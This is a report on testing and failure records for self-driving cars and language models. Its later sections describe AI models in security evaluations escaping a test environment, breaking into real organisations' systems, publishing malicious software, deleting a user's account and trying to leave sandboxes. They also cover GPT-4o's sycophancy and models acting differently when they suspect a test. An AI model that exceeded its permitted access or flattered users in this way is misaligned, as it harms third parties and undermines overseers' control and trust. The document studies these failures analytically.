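In one scenario, a user presents a business plan with bad figures. When the model criticises the figures, the user claims to have worked with a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. Many scenarios include a further message that adds pressure, sent only if the model has begun to give way. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

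Pass rates ranged from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. It covers attempts to get round a model's refusals and conflicts between the user's instructions and the developer's. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.03 on robustness and 4.88 on safety, the category for harmful requests and privacy. So a model that handles plain harmful requests well can do noticeably worse when someone tries to trick it.

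These scores depend on the judge model. On 50 conversations that people also rated, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, but the two agreed on whether a conversation was a pass, a borderline case or a failure only 70% of the time. They rarely agreed on which faults a model had shown. The ranking of models is probably sound, but a developer shouldn't rely on the judge's explanation of what went wrong.

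Petrova and Burden also found that models good at one behaviour tended to be good at others. A single underlying factor explained 60.2% of the variation in scores, and they suggest it might predict how well a model performs on untested behaviours. If so, a pass would be some evidence about shifts outside the tested families.

The evidence for this is still thin. All 37 behaviours come from one team and were scored by one judge, so a model whose responses that judge favours would do well on all of them. The factor also correlated at 0.72 with general capability among the 19 models that had both measures. Because it describes differences between models, it can't rule out a particular weakness in the best one. Another team could test the suggestion properly by writing scenarios for new behaviours and checking whether the existing scores predict the results.

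The 904 scenarios are also closer to a fixed attack set than to a search. The researchers used Petri to explore while building the test, but every model then faced the same scenarios, apart from the conditional follow-ups. The Go results suggest that passing such a test is much easier than withstanding a new search aimed at one model. A developer who trains on the published scenarios could raise a model's score without making it much harder to trick.

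People rated the realism of a sample of the scenarios at 4.10 out of 5 on average, but a model may still recognise a test that looks natural to a person. Petrova and Burden note that their process could miss failures that appear only after release.

### When a search finds nothing

If 300,000 random runs produce no failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one run in 100,000 under the conditions sampled. If a guided search of 300,000 runs finds no failure, the tester can't calculate such a bound. The result could be much stronger or much weaker evidence than the random sample, depending on how good the search is at finding failures.

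The nine-round Go experiment shows that a failed search can be misleading. The opponents from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did rather poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds could have reported that the program was robust. But the opponent from round 9, which trained for longer, beat the versions from every round. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker opponents had got stuck on poor strategies, so the apparent robustness came from a poor search.

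A developer can test a search by running it on systems with known faults, such as an earlier release. If the search finds nine in ten of those faults, then finding none in the new system is good evidence that it has no similar fault. As with planted defects, this applies only to faults that are about as easy to find as the known ones. The search also cannot find a fault outside its search space, however many times the developer runs it.

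### The objection that searched failures are contrived

A search that controls enough of the world can make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. A product's defender can reasonably say that a failure caused by a pedestrian walking into a car, or a pilot flying towards another aircraft, shows how powerful the search is but little about the product.

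Scoring failures by likelihood only partly answers the objection, because the likelihoods come from a model that may be wrong. The objection is right about many individual failures, but not all of them. The conflicting messages between three aircraft were a real design problem that engineers had found independently. Pedestrians do step off kerbs without waiting for a car to notice them. For image classifiers, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points to naturally occurring images that many different models find difficult.

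The objection also assumes that conditions arise by chance. Go players rarely build rings by accident, but once the attack was public, anyone who wanted to beat KataGo could use it in every game. Similarly, some of a chatbot's millions of users want it to misbehave and can share what works. No importance weight can correct for this, because P(x) changes as soon as people learn that x causes a failure.

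Few people try to knock over a warehouse robot, so the likelihood of a failure happening by chance matters more. A tester can take a contrived failure and gradually make the conditions more ordinary. If the robot falls when the floor is oily, the load is doubled and somebody shoves the cart, the tester can remove the shove, then halve the load, then dry part of the floor. The failure is probably of little practical importance if it disappears without the shove, but it is likely to happen to a customer if it persists when only a little oil is left.

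## Failure records of self-driving vehicles and robots

Nobody can dismiss a failure on a public road as contrived, because the conditions that caused it really occurred. But a record exists only if somebody noticed the failure and had a reason to report it.

### Who writes the records

Failures of self-driving cars are better documented than those of most robots, and the company operating the car usually writes the first account. In 2014, California introduced rules requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Every year, the companies also had to list their *disengagements*, the occasions when the software failed or the safety driver had to take over. These reports included the miles driven, so anyone could calculate a disengagement rate. But a low rate might mean better software,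 easier roads or a driver who waited longer before taking over.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of self-driving crashes since 2021. On 23 January 2026, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The required reports don't include the total miles each fleet drives, so they aren't enough on their own to calculate a crash rate.

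The records don't show who was at fault either. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Miami Beach in July 2026. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and pushed the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped. Waymo had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital.

Recall filings contain more explanation because the company has to describe the defect and the remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates a small number of crashes in much greater depth.

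These sources often disagree about the number of failures. Waymo listed 12 citations in its 2025 recall over school buses, but Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings (Khanna, 2025, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*). Both counts can be right because not every violation leads to a citation. A bus in one of the Austin incidents had cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and a district without them would probably have reported fewer violations. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that Waymo's filing for an older recall listed 16 collisions, while NHTSA opened its investigation after reports of 22 incidents.

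Records for other robots are much less useful here. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues found 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths. But a surgeon controls these robots directly, so the reports provide little evidence about learned policies. US employers must report deaths and severe injuries in warehouses, but not how many hours the robots worked. For home robots, the public records are mostly consumer complaints.

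### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

The following cases come mainly from recall filings and official investigations. The author, not the investigators, assigned each case its class of shift.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report, from 2019, reconstructs what the software did:

1. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.
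2. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each change it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path.
3. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it didn't expect her to keep walking across the road.
4. It recognised 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent, then held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless emergency stops.

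The safety driver was watching a show on a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

If Uber had tested pedestrians only at crosswalks, as the design suggests, this was an outside-family shift. Testing a wider range of pedestrian speeds or clothing would not have exposed the fault, but moving a pedestrian away from the crosswalk probably would have. It is common knowledge that people cross roads in the middle of a block. The child in Santa Monica also crossed mid-block, running out between queued cars. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was going 17 miles an hour and braked, and the child reported minor injuries.

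### What the car did after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because the software could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still.

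This also looks like an outside-family shift. Most collision tests end at the impact, so varying the pedestrian's speed would not have covered what followed. Combining known factors might not have helped either, because a simulator that can produce a pedestrian, a side impact and a pull-over would still need to simulate a person under the car. The missing test would start after the collision and check whether the car stays where it is.

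In the 2023 crash, another vehicle threw a person at a self-driving car, and this has happened again since. The Miami Beach cyclist is one example. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes another from Dallas, in which a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A tester who had read about the 2023 crash would have had good reason to simulate this kind of collision.

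Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in 10 million miles of driving is 63% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out that its vehicle had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Anyone who relied on those reports would have classified the case as an ordinary pedestrian collision.

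### The school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) describes a fault that came from two parts of the software. Waymo cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or across from a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. No collisions resulted.

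A stopped school bus with flashing lights is a standard situation, so this was probably an in-range shift, or no shift in the car's surroundings at all. The software had changed, so any tests the car passed before August were evidence about a different program. Repeating them on the new release might have exposed the fault if the simulated buses also triggered the mistaken prediction. The four classes describe changes in conditions, so they don't cover a conflict between two features inside the system.

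Waymo wrote that it deployed a fix "following successful validation", finishing on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

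The fix didn't end the violations, but it may have reduced them. Suppose NHTSA's count covers two months of school before the fix and eight months after it. If just over half of the incidents came after the fix, the monthly rate would still have fallen by nearly three-quarters. This calculation doesn't account for any change in how much the cars drove near school buses. NHTSA has not published the total, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

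At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, as it would have missed the distracted driver in Tempe, so the test has to include the people who back the software up.

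### Closed freeway lanes

The most important case of 2026 is harder to attribute to a lack of imagination, because the same kind of failure kept recurring after Waymo knew about it. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company expands in stages, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

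Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures |
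| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway driving and recalled 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy yet |

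California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, before the company stopped freeway driving elsewhere. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt in the state that year. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the October and November events. The dates are hard to match up because Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates three entries into one construction zone to 5 November. These may belong to the group of eight or be the three that Waymo dated to 9 November.

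Waymo gave two causes for the spring failures. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause suggests a combined shift, in which a line of cones and some other hazard appeared together. A test that varied both could have exposed the problem. The ramp signs in Phoenix look more like an out-of-range shift, since construction signs were surely familiar but the cars didn't recognise these.

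The autumn failures are more troubling because they came after Waymo had named the family, found causes and released an update for it. If the autumn closures looked like those in Waymo's June tests, the shift was in-range and the tests were too weak; otherwise, it was out-of-range and the tests were too narrow. We can't tell which from Waymo's July filing, because it describes the update but not the tests.

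The label "closed lane" also covers different kinds of closure. In another November incident, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic across the whole freeway. No cones marked that closure, so a test built around cones would not cover it.

A second recall in November is a clearer example of a combined shift. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo was following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer, and the car then had a collision. Separate tests of hand signals in clear view and of obstructed views without hand signals would have missed this combination.

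A car can also detect a hazard and still respond badly. In April, an empty Waymo on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) was to keep the cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding. Waymo dealt with the closed lanes similarly, by taking its cars off the freeways. Avoiding the shift can make the car safer, but it provides no evidence that the car can handle it.

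### Sorting many failures by cause

Failures are usually more ordinary than a handful of famous cases can suggest. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes of cars from Avride, a smaller company, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped or slow ones, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Any sensible test plan would include all three situations. Avride said its incidents per mile had fallen steadily, then recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026.

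In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues classified 5,328 disengagements from about 1.1 million miles of testing in California. They attributed 64% to the machine-learning system, which either made a mistake or decided too late. This identifies which part of the software failed, but not what change in conditions led to the failure. A perception failure could come from low sun, a strange vehicle or a dirty sensor, and each needs a different test. The study also had to rely on short descriptions written by the companies.

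Failure records would be more useful if each failure could be compared with the tests the car had passed beforehand, but companies rarely publish their full list of tests. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo turned crash records into tests. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided the crash every time.

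That is good evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes, but machines also make mistakes of their own. A human driver who has stopped for a school bus is unlikely to decide that the bus is waiting for room and drive on, so a test set built from human crashes would probably not include that situation.

### What failure-free miles can show

With enough exposure, a developer can put an upper bound on the failure rate without knowing what the failures would look like. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles this takes. The earlier 3/K rule applies with miles in place of families if fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles.

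A self-driving fleet that completes 275 million miles without a death has shown only that it is probably no worse than the average driver. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to show the same thing. Estimating its fatality rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

Injuries are more common, so the same formula requires fewer miles, 3.9 million at a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles. But a low rate of one outcome doesn't show that another is rare. Rivers cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Nearly all the school-bus and closed-lane events would leave that figure unchanged because nobody was hurt in them.

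*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how little a failure-free record predicts without other evidence. If we initially treat every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t miles without a failure, the chance of driving another s miles without one is t/(t + s). A system that has driven 275 million miles without a failure therefore has only a 50% chance of driving another 275 million without one. To have a 99% chance of driving the next million miles without a failure, it must already have driven 99 million without one.

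A developer with good independent reasons to expect a low failure rate can claim more than this. Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone can't show that the most demanding systems are reliable enough, such as flight controls that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, since a billion hours is over 100,000 years.

These formulas also assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo released a replacement for its faulty software after 77 days. If each of the 3,067 recalled cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 24 million miles in that time. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the fatality rate would be about twelve times the human average. The company could add the miles from earlier releases only by arguing that the update didn't make the car more dangerous, which would have been wrong for school buses.

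New places raise the same problem. Years of driving on city streets included few miles with freeway ramps, and the Phoenix failures came about five months after public freeway rides began. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping separate counts for freeways, school zones and each city, though each count will be much smaller. Testing in simulated hostile traffic takes far fewer miles, but it covers only the crashes the simulator can produce.

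### How often the next failure will be new

Failure records can also help estimate how much is still missing from them. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The *Good-Turing estimate* is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (total number of failures)

Suppose a company has 100 failures on file, and 30 of them are the only example of their kind. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 30/100, or 0.30. If we removed one failure from the file at random, there would be a 0.30 chance that the other 99 included none of its kind. The next failure should be of a new kind about as often, if it comes from the same source as these.

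With only 100 failures, the estimate is rough. If ten other kinds appeared exactly twice, its standard error would be about 6 percentage points.

Including the miles driven turns this into a rate. If the 100 failures happened over 50 million miles, the company should expect a new kind of failure about once every 1.7 million miles (50 million divided by 30). This is close to what a developer needs for the second half of the ISO 21448 safety claim, that unknown hazards are rare enough. The rate doesn't show how serious the new failures will be.

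The answer depends heavily on how finely somebody divides the failures into kinds. The same 100 failures could give any of these results:

| How finely the company divides them | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| By the rule broken, such as "entered a closed lane" | 5 | 0.05 |
| By the rule broken and the apparent cause | 30 | 0.30 |
| Also by weather, lighting and type of road | 70 | 0.70 |
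| Every failure is its own kind | 100 | 1.00 |

A company could get a reassuring estimate by sorting failures into broad kinds, and a critic could get a worrying one by using narrow kinds, so somebody should fix the sorting rule before looking at the estimate. For judging perturbation tests, it makes sense to put two failures in the same kind if one test would have exposed both. Under that rule, the mistaken prediction in September 2025 and the remote assistant's wrong answer in January 2026 are different kinds of failure, although both ended with a Waymo passing a school bus.

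Clusters of failures also distort the estimate. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day. If a company counts such a cluster as one failure, and no other failure is of that kind, it might be one of the 30 kinds seen only once. If the company counts all seven separately, 29 such kinds remain among 106 failures, and the estimate drops from 0.30 to 0.27, though the company has learned nothing that makes a new kind of failure less likely.

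The method also needs the next failure to come from the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones. A software release or a new city changes that mix, as does a new type of road. A company could use a long record of city driving to calculate a 0.05 probability that its next failure will be new, then find that most of its first freeway failures are new.

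## Failure records of language models

Public records of language model failures are less complete than car crash reports, and the most detailed ones come from the companies that built the models. When a car drives into a closed lane, its position is logged and often someone sees it happen. Usually only the user and the company can read a conversation in which a chatbot gives bad advice, and the user may never find out that the advice was bad.

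### What gets recorded

Some developers publish a post-mortem after a serious failure, and system cards describe troubling episodes from before a model's release. Incident databases collect cases from news reports and company statements, so they seldom contain more than those sources revealed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628*, for instance, summarises how a Claude model published malicious software during a test, and notes that Anthropic had not said when this happened. Such summaries don't show how many similar runs ended harmlessly.

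Intrusions by AI models have gone unnoticed for months. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts for intrusions. Anthropic's search found cases going back to April, and a later search found one from January. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Safeguard failures can also go unnoticed. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's chemical and biological classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

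Failure rates are harder to find than individual failures because developers rarely publish how many conversations their models have. The number of conversations is also a poor measure of exposure, since a conversation can range from a single question to a thirty-hour task.

### Running safeguards on past failures

For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected publicly reported conversations in which an AI assistant had caused trouble for the organisation using it, and labelled the kind of harm in each. They then ran current moderation systems on the conversations to see whether the systems would have prevented the incidents, and found a significant gap in protection.

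The most common hazard in the collection was misinformation, which helps explain the gap. Moderation systems mostly screen for content that is objectionable in itself, such as threats or abuse. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misstated the airline's refund rules for bereaved passengers. A filter without access to those rules would have no basis for flagging such an answer.

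The most common harm to organisations was damage to their reputation. This may be partly because the cases became public through journalists and users, who share embarrassing conversations more readily than dull ones. The collection is good evidence that safeguards miss real failures, but we can't use it to estimate what share of all failures they miss.

### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days.

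The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks made before release. Automated tests measured general helpfulness and abilities such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests checked for dangerous answers, and experts tried the model by hand. The company also gave the new version to a small share of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

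The automated results were good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while and its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

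Ordinary prompts exposed the fault, so users' behaviour had undergone an in-range shift or no shift at all. The system had changed, as it had in Waymo's school-bus failures. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

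The A/B test is the most instructive part because, unlike designed stress tests, it used real users' own requests, in roughly the proportions that the finished product would receive. But flattery tends to earn approval, so a test that counted approval could reward flattery. A better sample of conditions would not have helped. The same runs needed a second measurement, as with the robot that opened the drawer while straining its joints.

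### Four intrusions during security tests

The best-documented failures of 2026 happened during evaluations rather than customer use. Anthropic was measuring its models' hacking ability with *capture-the-flag* exercises, built by an outside company, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits. To measure the models' full ability, Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

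Anthropic's assessment from September 2026 covers four incidents, involving seven runs of between 10 and 34 hours each:

| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The intended solution is unclear | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
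| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Entered the company's systems; in the worst run, deleted a user's account | In the worst run, the model lost access |
| An internal research model | The target shut down partway through | Entered an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke its own target by accident, and the command for giving up didn't work | Entered an outside organisation's system and read personal information | The model used up its allowance of text |

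The models kept working on the task they had been given. Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing other goals, coordinating with other agents or hiding evidence.

Anthropic's explanation of the first three incidents changed within six weeks. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Although the transcripts were the same, anyone sorting failures by cause would have had to reclassify these three and revise any Good-Turing estimate based on those categories.

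The July report also presented it as somewhat reassuring that the internal model, the newest of the three it covered, had stopped by itself. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth, but the one good outcome on record was probably lucky.

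### What kind of shift this was

Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. The company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

Put that way, it sounds like a combined shift, and Anthropic was certainly familiar with the components. Before it finished training Mythos 5, it had built practice tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model for accepting that they were impossible. It also knew that models look for signs that a situation is artificial.

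A shift counts as combined only if someone had tested each of its ingredients. Anthropic started adapting its audits to include impossible tasks and runs of thousands of steps only after the incidents. The audit also can't include a real server that the model mistakes for a simulated one. It can imitate a real server, but every server in the audit is simulated, so a model that believes this is right. Relative to the tests Anthropic had run, the incidents therefore involved an outside-family shift made largely of known parts.

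Mythos 5 would probably have passed a short test of whether it could recognise a real server, so testing the parts separately might have given false reassurance. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results that Mythos 5 had received from its environment during the incident, one result per copy and without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of these results as signs of a real system, but during the incident the model's reasoning had clearly treated only 1% that way.

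### Editing the evidence

Anthropic then did something close to a perturbation test after the fact. It cut a transcript at a chosen action, changed what the model had just seen and let the model continue. A second model judged whether the first still took the harmful step. Because everything else before the cut stayed the same, a difference between versions suggests that the edit caused it.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model then did |
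|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | Acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the server was real | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Internal model | None | Backed away in 5.5% |
| Internal model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Backed away in 0% |
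| Internal model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Backed away in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged the real company's system in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction not to access the system | 0% |

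The second row is the most worrying. With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but its actions barely changed. A tester who scored only what the model wrote about its situation would have seen a large improvement.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. Its fault was assuming that it had permission, and telling it otherwise worked. Its incident looks much like the others from outside, but a test family that varied realism would have missed this assumption, so the two kinds of failure need different tests.

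When Anthropic began the internal model's reasoning with a neutral statement, which serves as a control, the model backed away in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% when nothing was inserted. Inserting text may have some effect regardless of its content, much as any rewording can change a refusal rate, but the jump to 100% is far too large for this to explain.

In another experiment, Mythos 5 received a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% with one step in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. The number of intervening steps works as a severity level, and adding just one step had a large effect.

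In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked outside testers to check that each exercise is solvable, and to state limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("you do not have internet access"). The edits support the second of these repairs, since a direct instruction stopped Opus 4.7 completely. But the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely ran for between about 1,300 and 2,100 actions, and an instruction at the start may have lost its effect long before the end. An early instruction may also work better than the reminder did, because it would arrive before the model had committed to a plan. Nobody can tell from these replays, because they all begin after the model had left the intended exercise.

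The whole replay method is limited because a replayed model starts with a history of questionable actions and may continue simply because of them. Anthropic also used a model to make up the results in longer replays, and it trusts comparisons between versions more than any single percentage.

### Recreating the conditions

To see how models behave from the beginning, Anthropic built new simulated scenarios. One is a faulty capture-the-flag exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outside organisation's system or deceiving a person. In another scenario, a model can't complete ordinary programming and data tasks without leaving its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which it is supposed to work.

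| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the fall in the rate of harmful action from 82% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This looks less like steady progress when older models are included. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 acted harmfully less often than the two newest models, so Mythos 5 seems to have been an unusually bad model between two groups of more ordinary ones. The sandbox results do show a downward trend. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet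 4.6.

A low score on the first test does not guarantee that a model is safe, either. Opus 4.7 has one of the lowest rates, yet it attacked a real company in four runs. The test recreates an impossible task, whereas Opus 4.7's mistake depended heavily on a coincidence of names.

A third scenario imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore expose at least one kind of bad model, which makes the results for the other eight more informative.

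### Anthropic's doubts about its own simulation

Anthropic warns against reading the 82% or the 30% as a forecast. The model that runs the scenario tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. The company also does not know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission.

The more basic problem is that the models were in a simulation. In every harmful run, the model had said that its surroundings were fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. A language model had in fact written those people's messages, so a model that noticed the clumsy writing and concluded that nobody could be hurt was right. The same habit led to real harm in the incidents, but the simulation results can't show whether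 a model looks for excuses or is simply good at spotting fakes.

The newer models less often concluded that the scenario was simulated, and when they did, they less often acted harmfully. The second change is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on the model guessing correctly whether a scenario is real, though evaluation awareness could still account for part of that change.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a separate incident in August, from its own hacking tests of Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. More runs of the same scenarios won't settle this, because both explanations predict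 a low rate of bad behaviour in them.

### A warning within the noise

Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found a decision that probably made the model worse. It had trained two versions, only one of which practised on the impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. The company worried that these tasks made the model lazy. The version trained without them also lost points for asking unnecessary questions, and employees found it much more usable.

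The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic chose it because the difference was within the variation it had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic now regards removing the practice tasks as a mistake.

The company later resumed training from a midpoint with a wider set of such tasks. In scenarios written after the incidents, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning. The earlier tests may have shown so little difference because they rarely created the conditions in which the two versions would behave differently.

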